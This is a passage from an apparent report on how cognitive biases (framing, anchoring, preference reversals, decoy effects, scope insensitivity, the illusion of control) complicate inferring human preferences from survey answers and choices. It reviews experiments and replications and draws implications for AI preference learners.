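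The other experiment asked people whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. The default made no overall difference this time (60.5% against 61.1%), but the wording made a large one. Of those who saw "Notify me about more health surveys", 91.7% agreed to be notified, compared with 28.9% of those who saw "Do NOT notify me". The effect reversed when Chandrashekar and colleagues offered information about organ donation instead, with 24.9% agreeing under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative one.

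The most likely explanation is that people missed the "NOT". An ordinary question, such as whether they would be interested in hearing about other surveys, appeared just above the tick boxes. Under both wordings, most people ticked "yes" to the surveys and "no" to the organ donation material, as if they had answered the question and skipped the line below it. A learner that took the ticks literally would conclude that most people who saw the negative wording wanted information about organ donation and no surveys, which is probably the opposite of what they wanted.

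### Arbitrary prices

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number shifts a later judgement towards it. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published an experiment with 55 business students at MIT. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each of six products, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

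The students were nevertheless consistent about which products were better. Almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this combination "coherent arbitrariness" and concluded that people know roughly how products compare but have little idea what any of them is worth in money.

Anchoring is very reliable when people estimate factual quantities. In the Many Labs project, people estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after being given a high or low figure, and the effects were larger than in the original study. The evidence for anchoring on prices is much weaker. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little sign of anchoring in what people would pay for ordinary goods or gambles. Maniadis and two other economists also repeated another of Ariely and colleagues'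 experiments, in which people set a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect. A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies found that anchors had a moderate average effect on prices.

Anchors may matter most when people know least, which would explain the difference. Someone unsure of Everest's height may take the starting figure as a hint, whereas most shoppers have some idea what a bottle of wine costs. An assistant that asks users for prices should trust the answers less when the product is unfamiliar. If the same anchor raises every price in a list, the learner can still rank the products and choose the best one for a fixed budget. But it cannot tell whether the user would want to buy a keyboard at $30, because that depends on whether the true figure is closer to $16 or $56.

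### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also rank two options differently when they price them than when they choose between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately.

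Of 173 students who named selling prices, 127 gave the long shot a higher price every time they had chosen the likely win. The opposite reversal was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran one experiment with buying prices and another with real money. In the real-money experiment, they reminded 14 students of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. The table shows the share of all pairs that produced each kind of reversal.

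| Experiment | Chose the likely win but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the likely win higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Ordinary noise doesn't explain this well. If people have one preference between the bets and express it correctly more often than not, most choices and most prices should favour the same bet. In all three experiments, slightly more than half the choices favoured the likely win, but between 61% and 88% of the prices favoured the long shot. People weren't indifferent between the bets either. They rated the strength of their preference at about 3 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), even for choices that their prices later contradicted.

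Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation resembles anchoring. People pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. The results for 49 pairs of bets support this. Prize sizes affected people's prices but not their choices, while the sizes of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

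The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the reversals came from careless experiments, so in 1979 they tried to eliminate the reversals with real money and tighter controls. The reversals persisted, and many laboratories have since found them too. Slovic later reported that most people kept both answers when he pointed out the conflict and let them change either. Some economists expected repeated trading to remove the inconsistency, but after running a market experiment, the economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues doubted that such markets generally reveal preferences free of anomalies.

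This is perhaps the best established of the presentation effects covered here, and it bears directly on how to collect feedback. Asking people to compare two options could produce the opposite ranking from asking them to score each option separately. A developer who used only one of these methods would not notice anything wrong, since the answers may be consistent with each other.

### A third option that nobody wants

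Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose a cheap, plain hotel or a better, more expensive one. A booking site then adds a third hotel that costs as much as the better one but is slightly worse. Almost nobody chooses it, but it may make the better hotel look like a good deal. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this decoy effect in 1982. In their experiments, adding an option clearly inferior to one of the others raised the superior option's share of choices by about nine percentage points on average.

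The noisy-rational formula does not allow this. It makes the probability of choosing each option proportional to e^(β × reward). If β is 1, the two original hotels each have a reward of 0 and the decoy has a reward of −3, then the original hotels each have a weight of 1 and the decoy has a weight of e^(−3), or about 0.05. The decoy is chosen 0.05/2.05, or 2.4%, of the time, and the original hotels split the remaining choices equally.

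| Options on offer | Plain hotel | Better hotel | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hotels | 50% | 50% | – |
| Three hotels, according to the formula | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| Three hotels, with a decoy effect of nine points | 39% | 59% | 2% |

When each option has a fixed reward, adding an option can only reduce how often the others are chosen, so no value of β can raise the better hotel's share from 50% to 59%. A learner that saw only the last row would infer that the better hotel's reward is higher by 0.4, the natural logarithm of 59/39. If the site had instead added a worse version of the plain hotel, the learner would infer a gap of about the same size in favor of the plain hotel.

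The effect is reliable when experimenters describe the options with a few numbers, such as a price and a quality score out of 100, but much less reliable when they present the options more realistically. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported 38 studies in which they replaced some of the numbers with photographs or with direct experience, such as tasting a drink. The effect usually vanished and occasionally reversed. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect with various products and descriptions, of which only 11 clearly succeeded.

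Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse than one of the other two options and don't already have a strong preference between those two. Itamar Simonson, another marketing researcher, made a similar complaint about the failed replications. A photograph of a slightly shabbier room may not look clearly worse to everyone, so it doesn't fairly test how people choose when they can see that one option is worse. The reply is a reasonable defence of the psychology, but it also supports much of the practical criticism, because if the effect needs neat numbers and undecided customers, it will seldom distort ordinary choices by much.

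Typical RLHF comparisons involve only two answers, so no third answer can act as a decoy. Some developers have annotators rank several answers together, but long texts are more like photographs than scores out of 100, which suggests that any decoy effect would be weak. It might be stronger when the set includes an answer and an obviously damaged copy of it, because the annotator can see at once which is worse.

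The formula can also fail when people are not biased. Suppose a traveller is undecided between the two hotels, and the site lists the better one twice under different names. The formula treats the listings as three equal options and gives the plain hotel 33%, but a sensible traveller would still choose it about half the time. A learner should therefore record which options were on offer, even if it ignores decoys.

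### Are there preferences to find?

Many psychologists take these results to mean that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. On this view, which Slovic did much to develop, people construct an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The word "saved" brings lives to mind, and a request for a price brings the prize to mind, so the answer depends on both the person and the question. If people construct their preferences this way, there may be no true preference for an answer to differ from, and so no error in the usual sense.

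Plott defends an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, clear instructions and real consequences to find out what they are. His experiment with Kathryn Zeiler, in which the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared, is evidence for this. Preference reversals that survive careful instructions and real money are evidence against it. So are Spicer and colleagues' results, at least for gambles, because their participants' choices became stable with practice, but the participants were using rules of thumb. However, those participants received no feedback on how their gambles turned out, so they had little chance to discover their preferences.

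The evidence doesn't support the strongest version of the constructed-preference thesis. People who are offered the same gambles again make the same choice about four times in five, and almost everyone in the anchoring experiment agreed that a keyboard was worth more than a trackball. Anchors and decoys have less influence on familiar or realistic goods. Few people would prefer 600 deaths to 400, however the disease problem was worded. People seem to have firm preferences when one option is much better or when they know the options well. They construct their answers mainly when the options are close, unfamiliar or hard to compare.

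A learner can still infer a good deal from people like this by looking for preferences that survive a change of wording or a switch from choosing to pricing, and treating those as real. For other preferences, the usual advice is to vary the presentation and average the results, but the average depends on what share of people see each version. In the disease problem, 47% of participants choose the certain programme if half see each wording, but 62% do if 80% see the wording about lives saved. Adding participants would make either percentage more precise but wouldn't show which mixture of wordings is right, so the developer's choice of mixture affects what the learner infers people want.

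Another approach is to show the same person both wordings and ask whether she sees any difference between them. If she says they are the same and changes one of her answers, the learner has some reason to prefer the revised answer. If she stands by both answers, as most of Slovic's participants did with their bets and prices, the learner should record that she has no settled preference between the two options. It can't do this if it assigns each option a single reward. The closest it can come is to give both options the same reward, which would mean that she is indifferent.

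## Valuation surveys: scope insensitivity

The amount people would pay for something should usually depend on how much of it is on offer. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, for example, would presumably pay more to save 200,000. Scope insensitivity means giving too little weight to quantity. Most of the evidence for it comes from contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something nobody sells, such as a cleaner river or the survival of a species.

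Governments use these surveys to judge whether a public project is worth its cost, and public authorities have used them to claim compensation from polluters. Surveys are often the only source of information. For example, a person may be glad that a remote wilderness exists but never plan to go there, and her purchases won't show that she values it. Economists call the amount she would pay to keep it a nonuse value, and *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (Whitehead, 2024) points out that only surveys can estimate it.

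### The bird study

In the best-known test of scope, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in Atlanta malls about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. They described a regulation that would force owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, and explained that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. They reminded the shoppers of their income, expenses and other uses for the money, then asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year. (Trial runs had shown that the phrase "willing to pay" confused people.)

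Each shopper received one of three versions at random. The versions differed only in how many birds the netting would save and what share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl this was. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, gives the results:

| Birds saved each year | Share of the population, as described | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
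| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

A hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by 10%. Scope elasticity expresses this as the percentage change in stated value for a one per cent change in quantity. Between the two extremes it is

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095/4.605 = 0.02.

An elasticity of 1 means value rises in proportion to quantity, and 0 means quantity makes no difference. The next table shows what a person who offers $80 for 2,000 birds would offer for 200,000.

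| Scope elasticity | Offer for 200,000 birds |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | $88 |
| 0.1 | $127 |
| 0.2 | $201 |
| 0.5 | $800 |
| 1 | $8,000 |

The shoppers were less sensitive to quantity than most models allow. Chan and colleagues use a logarithm to reduce a simulated person's sensitivity to reward size. If each bird counted as one unit of reward, that logarithm would still raise the offer by about 60%.

A learner that took such answers at face value could make very poor choices. Given a choice between three separate programmes that each save 2,000 birds and one that saves 200,000, it would value the three at $240 in total and the one at $88, so it would save 6,000 birds instead of 200,000.

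### What an optimal chooser would pay

A low elasticity is not necessarily an error. Most goods are worth less per unit the more of them a person has, so value should usually rise more slowly than quantity. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) cites an analysis by Amiran and Hagen that concluded that any elasticity between 0 and 1 is compatible with the usual economic assumptions about preferences.

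More of something can even be worse. Carson describes a California survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake. People valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but they thought the third was hardly better than leaving the lake alone. They had good reason, because the third rise would have toppled many of the mineral towers the lake is famous for.

However, diminishing value is a poor explanation for the bird study, because it has little effect on changes that are small compared with the whole, and even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population. Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of the total number of waterfowl, so that each extra bird matters less to her than the last. Losing 2,000 of 8.5 million birds lowers her utility by 0.000235, and losing 200,000 lowers it by 0.0238, about 101 times as much. Her elasticity would therefore be very close to 1.

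A limited budget does not explain the answers either. Few households could pay $8,000 a year to protect waterfowl. But if saving 200,000 birds is worth $88 to someone, saving 2,000 should be worth about 88 cents, and her budget does not prevent her from giving that lower figure.

A better defence is that the shoppers cared about something other than the number of waterfowl. Several economists whom Carson cites object that the proportional standard treats stopping oil from killing birds as equivalent to adding the same number of birds to the population. Someone who thinks companies should not leave waste oil in open ponds may want the ponds covered however many birds land in them. That preference would be coherent, and an elasticity of 0.02 would describe it correctly. But a learner would then have to attach the value to covering the ponds and not to the birds, and the dollar amounts alone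 do not show which one the person valued.

### The dispute after the *Exxon Valdez*

The bird study came out of litigation over the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989. The public authorities were likely to use contingent valuation to put a price on the damage, so Exxon hired the study's team to examine the method. In a later foreword to the report by Desvousges and colleagues, team member Kevin Boyle writes that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or the conduct of the studies, although the team knew its findings might end up in court. The method's defenders had interests too. Carson, for example, worked on the survey that Alaska commissioned to value the damage.

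Daniel Kahneman had raised the problem five years before the spill. He reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to preserve fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. He thought people were expressing an ideological commitment rather than an economic value. In 1992, he and Jack Knetsch argued that people who answer such surveys are buying moral satisfaction, which depends little on the size of the good.

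Carson found that Kahneman had never published a statistical test, and that Kahneman's graph showed people would pay about 50% more for all of Ontario than for Muskoka. "Only slightly" more was therefore an exaggeration, but 50% is still a weak response when Ontario is so much larger.

Kahneman and Knetsch's 1992 survey asked three groups about progressively narrower goods. The first group offered an average of $136 for environmental services, the second $152 for better disaster preparedness, and the third $123 for rescue equipment and personnel. When the first group then divided its total among narrower goods, it allotted only $14 to rescue equipment and personnel. Carson replies that people who have already paid for a broader programme should want less of any one part of it, and that no one who was asked about environmental services would have guessed that these included disaster preparedness.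 Both points are reasonable, and the groups of 66 to 78 people were too small for the study to settle much.

In 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded that people often have no preferences about such goods for a survey to measure. In its review of the method, the OECD notes that Hausman still held this view in 2012, when he wrote that respondents "invent their answers on the fly".

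Carson's main reply was a list of more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, and those asked about the larger amount offered significantly more. Nineteen concerned goods with substantial nonuse value, which the critics considered the hardest case. He blamed failures to find this difference on small samples, vague descriptions and hurried interviews in malls or by telephone. He also cited a comparison of 616 pairs of estimates, each matching a survey estimate with one based on what people actually spent on a similar good. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98, so the sums people name in surveys do vary with the good.

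But a statistically significant effect can be small. Carson reanalysed the bird study without the most extreme answers and found that offers rose significantly with the number of birds. However, his equation predicts that they rise only from about $48 for the smallest programme to about $64 for the largest, an elasticity of roughly 0.07. Carson concedes that the study probably belongs among those that support the critics.

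A smaller study by David Schkade and John Payne used the same questionnaire but had people think aloud as they answered. When Carson left out the six highest of the 87 offers, the averages were $38, $45 and $61. The offers of people who took more time therefore rose with scope, but the elasticity was still only 0.1.

The critics' own data also include a much stronger response to scope. Diamond and colleagues asked some people what they would pay to protect one wilderness area in the Rocky Mountains, and others what they would pay to protect all 57, which together covered about ten times as much land. The average offers were $29 and $79, an elasticity of about 0.44. The difference between one area and 57 may be easier to grasp than that between "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of a bird population.

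### How large the response usually is

Later reviews have focused less on whether people respond to quantity and more on how much they respond. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, collected 111 studies and judged that 54% failed a scope test. The failure rate rose from 49% in studies up to 2001 to 59% in later ones, so better survey methods had not solved the problem. Only 21 of the studies allowed a suitable estimate of elasticity. Twelve of these had an elasticity below 0.2, including nine below 0.1, and only three were above 0.5.

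The chapter appeared in a book that BP funded after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010. Whitehead, who worked for the state of Florida on a claim against BP, criticises the chapter for classifying one study as a failure although the study's abstract reports a pass, and for leaving out every study that asked the same person about several quantities. He also sees no objective basis for treating 0.2 or 0.5 as the minimum acceptable elasticity.

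These objections weaken the count of passes and failures more than they weaken the elasticities. A study can fail a significance test because it is small. If people ignored quantity, only about one test in twenty would pass at the usual threshold, but nearly half did. Unless a very large number of failures went unpublished, the most plausible reading is that people respond to quantity, but usually weakly.

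The method of analysis also affects the result. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed surveys that ask each person to accept or refuse a single price. They ran 52 comparisons in which theory predicts one group will value a good more than another. Between about a quarter and three quarters of the comparisons showed a significant difference, depending on how they converted the yes and no answers into dollars.

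Only nine of the 52 concerned scope, and four of those passed at a lenient threshold on one standard estimate. Nine is too few to say how common scope insensitivity is, and Whitehead and colleagues warn against reading their results as a verdict on contingent valuation. Still, the wide range suggests that some of the disagreement is about statistics rather than people's behavior.

Lopes and Kipperberg asked 1,400 Norwegians whether they would accept a yearly tax increase to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. Each person read about one of four spills, the smallest of which would soil 5 kilometres of coast and the largest 400. The estimated value of preventing the spill rose from 1,086 kroner for the smallest to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 kroner for the larger ones. Lopes and Kipperberg report an elasticity of 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills. With a method that assumes less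 about how values vary between people, the estimates for those two spills were 1,141 and 1,327 kroner, and the elasticity fell to 0.08.

Elasticity can be calculated in more than one way. Lopes and Kipperberg divide each change by the midpoint between the two values, which gives higher figures than using logarithms when the quantities are far apart. The table applies both formulas to the studies above.

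| Comparison | Elasticity from logarithms | Elasticity from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or 200,000 birds, mall survey | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 or 200,000 birds, thinking aloud, highest offers removed | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Smallest or largest Norwegian spill, main estimate | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Smallest or largest Norwegian spill, fewer assumptions | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| One or 57 wilderness areas | 0.44 | 0.57 |

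Lopes and Kipperberg consider an elasticity of 0.2 adequate, and the Norwegian study's main estimate meets that threshold on one formula but not the other. For a learner, though, the size of the response is what matters, and an elasticity near 0.1 means that a spill 80 times as large is worth only about 1.7 times as much to prevent. Dugstad, Grimsrud and Kipperberg (2021) explain in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* that researchers have begun to separate the statistical significance of a scope effect from its economic significance.

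### Why people neglect quantity

Kahneman later explained this result by suggesting that people judge by a typical image. The question about oil ponds brings to mind one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and the amount people offer reflects how upsetting that image is. The number of birds does not change the image, so it hardly changes the offer. Kahneman thought the same habit explained why people neglect how long an experience lasts.

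In 2004 Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich tested a similar idea by asking students what they would donate to save one panda or four. When dots on a map represented the pandas, students offered considerably more for four. When photographs replaced the dots, they offered about the same for four as for one. One way to write their idea is

value = A^α × S^(1 − α),

where A is the strength of feeling that a single case arouses, S is the quantity, and α is how far the person relies on feeling instead of calculation. The scope elasticity is then 1 − α. A person who only calculates has an elasticity of 1, and a person who only feels has an elasticity of 0. The formula fits the idea that vivid descriptions reduce attention to numbers, but it does not explain why the mall shoppers were so insensitive, since they saw no photographs of dying birds.

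How the survey described the quantity may have contributed. Lopes and Kipperberg mention a meta-analysis in which people's answers varied more with quantity when researchers gave absolute amounts. The bird study gave both numbers and percentages. A shopper who paid attention only to the percentages would have read "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%", which all sound small. Desvousges and colleagues had added the percentages because people in earlier discussion groups tended to calculate them on their own.

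Kahneman and Knetsch attribute scope insensitivity to moral satisfaction, which is close to what economists call warm glow, the pleasure of having contributed. Carson replies that motives are irrelevant as long as people would actually pay. That may be enough for a cost-benefit analysis, but a learner that acts for someone has to infer what she is paying for. If she values the act of giving, an assistant that saves more birds without her knowledge does not provide what she wanted.

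Warm glow is a more convincing explanation for donations than for taxes and higher prices, which people pay whether or not they feel generous. In the Norwegian study, some people said that the tax was close to what they usually gave to charity, or that they would pay for any good environmental cause. Allowing for these people raised the midpoint elasticity from 0.27 to 0.38. The statistical tests of scope did not improve, so warm glow may explain some of the insensitivity but probably not most of it.

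People may also doubt that a large programme will work, or that a large disaster will happen. Carson describes a survey in which people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. Lopes and Kipperberg told all respondents that a spill was certain within ten years unless the government acted. When asked afterwards, respondents on average put the probability of the smallest spill at 54% and of the largest at 27%. Adjusting for these beliefs raised the midpoint elasticity to 0.41, a larger improvement than from any other explanation they tried.

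If someone would pay little to prevent a very large spill because she thinks it unlikely, she is not neglecting scope, and a learner that ignored her beliefs would underestimate how much she minds. But differences in belief cannot plausibly explain the bird study, because all three groups read about the same netting over the same kind of pond. If people valued each bird equally, answers of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 would mean they thought the netting was about 90 times less likely to work for the larger number.

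In a second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, one group valued local centres that would prevent 90% of the damage from small oil spills. Another valued the same centres plus regional ones that would prevent 75% of the damage from large spills. Answers again suggested insensitivity to scope, which Carson attributes partly to the lower success rate for large spills. His explanation is weak, because the second programme included everything in the first, and preventing 75% of the damage from large spills should still add some value.

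Boyle, Desvousges and colleagues (1994), in *An Investigation of Part-Whole Biases in Contingent-Valuation Studies*, considered five explanations for the bird results and found none completely satisfactory. More than one probably contributes. Some of the insensitivity reflects reasonable doubts or diminishing value, and the rest comes from people neglecting the number, so a learner should not correct every answer by the same amount.

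### One victim or many

Research on charity has produced the stronger claim that people may give less when more people need help, which psychologists call compassion fade. In 2005 Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to treating either one sick child or a group of eight, at the same total cost. People gave more to a single child whose name and photograph they had seen than to a group of eight identified in the same way.

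In a related study published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 for completing a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. This preference for one identified person over a statistical group is called the identifiable-victim effect. Fundraisers have relied on it for years.

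The evidence for the identifiable victim effect now looks weak. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed that evidence and found signs of publication bias. They also repeated the Rokia experiment with hypothetical donations and found no difference between the identified girl and the statistics. Rajarshi Majumder and colleagues repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with about 2,000 Americans and also found no special advantage for a single identified child.

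Both replications used online participants who imagined donating, so they do not rule out an effect on real donations or in response to a moving television appeal. But there is little reason to design a learner to assume that people generally prefer helping one person to helping many. Maier and colleagues suggest that scope insensitivity better describes their result, since people offered about as much for one girl as for millions of people.

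Even that conclusion needs some caution, because the amount a person donates does not measure how much she values the whole outcome. A person who gives $20 to a charity does not expect it to save all four pandas or feed every hungry child. If $20 buys the same amount of food whether the charity is helping a hundred children or a million, she has no reason to give more to the larger appeal. A contingent valuation survey instead asks what the whole programme is worth to her, assuming everyone else will pay too.

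Separate experiments by Maier and colleagues, also from 2023, support this distinction. The researchers asked people what they would give to help one person, and then to help a group. This raised donations, but in four studies with 2,045 participants the amounts did not increase with the size of the group. In a fifth study, which used contingent valuation, people did respond to quantity. Insensitivity in donations is therefore weaker evidence of an error than insensitivity in a well-designed valuation survey.

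### Does seeing both quantities help?

In most of these experiments, each person saw only one quantity. Someone who reads that netting would save 20,000 birds may not know whether that is a lot. Hsee calls this a problem of evaluability, which is how easily a person can judge a feature without a comparison. In 1996 he asked students what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries.

| How students saw the dictionaries | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
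|---|---|---|
| One alone | $24 | $20 |
| Both together | $19 | $27 |

Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. Comparing the dictionaries let people judge the number of entries, which reversed their ranking. In a similar experiment from 1998, people who saw only one serving of ice cream offered $2.26 for seven ounces in an overfilled cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in a larger, underfilled one. Andrew Vonasch and colleagues repeated several experiments from the 1998 paper in 2023, mostly successfully, so this effect is better established than the identifiable victim effect.

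Comparison also changes which victims people favor. Kogut and Ritov found that people gave more to a single child than to a group when they saw only one of the appeals, but preferred the group when they had to choose between the two. Similarly, Carson reports that people almost always offer more for larger amounts of a good when surveyed about several amounts in turn.

Critics object that these people may only be trying to look consistent. They can see that 200,000 birds is more than 2,000 and add a few dollars without considering how much more the birds are worth. The Mono Lake answers suggest that some people think harder than that, since they did not simply offer more for more water. Whitehead and colleagues cite another study, on forest pests, in which single questions showed no significant scope effect but a series of questions did. They attribute this to the greater precision of having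 several answers per person.

Pairwise choices can also fail to show how much more people value one option than another. Suppose 99% of people prefer saving 20,000 birds to saving 2,000, and 99% also prefer saving 200,000 to saving 2,000. With β set to 1, the noisy-rational formula gives a reward gap of 4.6 in both cases. The learner gets the order right but cannot infer that the second gap should be larger. To estimate how much the extra birds are worth, it needs choices where people must give something up to save them, such as a choice between saving 2,000 birds with a $10 tax and saving 200,000 birds with a $50 tax.

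Comparison also helps only when the options differ in the same quantity. If one plan saves 20,000 birds and the other repairs a playground, seeing them together does not help people judge whether 20,000 is a large number. They may rely on the image of the oiled bird and make the same choice whether the first plan saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. A learner could reduce this problem by adding a third plan for reference, or by telling people how many birds the region has and how many a typical programme saves.

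The side-by-side answer is not always better, either. In 2004 Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued that comparison can make people care too much about differences they would never notice afterwards. A buyer who sees two televisions together in a shop may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture, although at home she will have no second screen to compare it with. The torn dictionary may be a similar case if its owner will see the cover every day and rarely look up an obscure term. When an option's value lies in a person's own experience of it, judging it alone may better predict that person's satisfaction.

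A bird's survival does not depend on whether anyone notices the difference in numbers, so side-by-side judgements, which draw attention to the numbers, are more likely than separate ratings to show what a person wants on reflection. For outcomes like these, a learner should prefer side-by-side judgements and vary both the quantities and the costs. Comparisons will usually keep the learner from ranking 2,000 birds above 200,000, but they will not show how many dollars or playgrounds the other 198,000 birds are worth.

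## Experiments on games of chance: illusion of control and optimism

Lottery players who pick their own numbers are no more likely to win than those who take random ones, but many still prefer to pick, perhaps because choosing makes them feel that they will win. In 1975 Ellen Langer defined this illusion of control as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". An illusion of control is an error by definition, because it is a false belief about the odds, whereas researchers disagree about whether loss aversion and scope insensitivity are errors. They also disagree about what causes the illusion of control and how many people have it.

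### Langer's lottery

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes in detail Langer's best-known experiment, a lottery among office workers. Tickets cost $1 and carried pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own ticket, and the experimenter handed tickets to 26 others. Shortly before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

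The prize was the $53 from ticket sales, so each ticket was worth $1 on average. If people were asking only for their expected winnings, the choosers thought they had a 16% chance of winning and the others thought they had a 4% chance, when the actual chance was 2%.

Langer thought people confuse chance with skill. In a game of skill, people choose their materials, compete with opponents, become familiar with the task and get involved in it. She argued that any of these features could make people act as if they had some control over a game of pure chance. To test involvement, she revealed three lottery numbers to one group over successive days and to another all at once. She then let both groups exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with obviously better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second. The first group was also more confident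 of winning.

However, an asking price is a poor measure of belief. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that people who chose their ticket may have asked for more because they liked the player on it, or because they expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won. Ownership alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups owned their tickets.

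A system that infers preferences would need to know which explanation is right. If a seller asks $8.67 because she overestimates her chances, a helper acting for her should use the true odds and take a lower offer. If she wants compensation for regret she really would feel, the helper should hold out for her price.

### Failed replications and a favourable average

Twenty years later, Anton Kühberger and three colleagues tried to reproduce the difference in asking prices in four experiments and failed each time. They found only two reports of the effect, Langer's own and one by another group, and suggested that these might be exceptions in "a sea of unreported failures to replicate".

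The second group replied in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and Leslie, 1995) that there could just as well be unpublished successes, and that Kühberger's participants were presumably Austrian, whereas Langer's and their own were American. They also cited a 1975 experiment by Camille Wortman that used a red marble and a blue one. One stood for a prize the participant wanted and the other for a prize she did not want. Participants put both marbles into a coffee can. Those who then drew one without looking felt they had more influence over its colour than did those who watched the experimenter draw. This is better evidence than an asking price because Wortman asked about influence directly, although a participant who had put the marbles in herself might have thought she remembered where they were.

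Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec also struggled to reproduce Langer's effects on confidence and betting, according to Clark and Wohl. The team then asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while they played a slot machine or roulette, and classified most of the thoughts they voiced as irrational. That finding helped make the illusion of control central to theories of problem gambling, but gamblers don't necessarily believe the irrational things they say while playing.

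The published experiments look much more favourable on average. In *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, Stefan and David (2013) put the mean effect at 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). At that size, the average person in a condition meant to produce the illusion would score higher than about 73% of people in the comparison condition.

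It is less clear what the 0.62 measures. Stefan and David warn that the experiments used such different measures that they may concern different phenomena. Definitions vary just as much. *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery* lists some from gambling research, including beliefs about skill, rituals meant to improve one's chances and attempts to get help from a higher power. A learner cannot determine from an average across such experiments whether choosing changes what people believe about the odds.

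Economists have mostly found little or no illusion of control. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *Click'n'Roll*, suspected that this was because economists had only let people control how a gamble is resolved, for example by rolling the dice, whereas psychologists had sometimes let people choose the gamble itself. They tested both kinds of control with real money. They adapted a task in which a person decides how many of 100 boxes to collect, knowing that one contains a bomb. Each box adds to her earnings, but she loses everything if she collects the bomb. People who felt in control should have collected more boxes or thought the bomb easier to avoid. Neither kind of control affected their choices or their beliefs about winning.

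### Does choosing create the illusion?

Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm Langer's effect. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people, each comparing people who chose an option with people who received one at random. In the first nine, choosing gave no advantage, so it should have changed only how people felt. The tenth and eleventh included conditions in which choosing did help. The table shows some of the results.

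| Task | Measure | Chose | Received at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of six numbers, one of which wins | Felt likelihood of winning, 1 to 9 | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| One of six numbers | Amount bet out of $0.50 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| One of six colours on a roulette wheel | Amount bet out of $0.50 | $0.12 | $0.11 |
| One of four identical-looking chocolates | Expected satisfaction, 1 to 9 | 6.03 | 5.94 |
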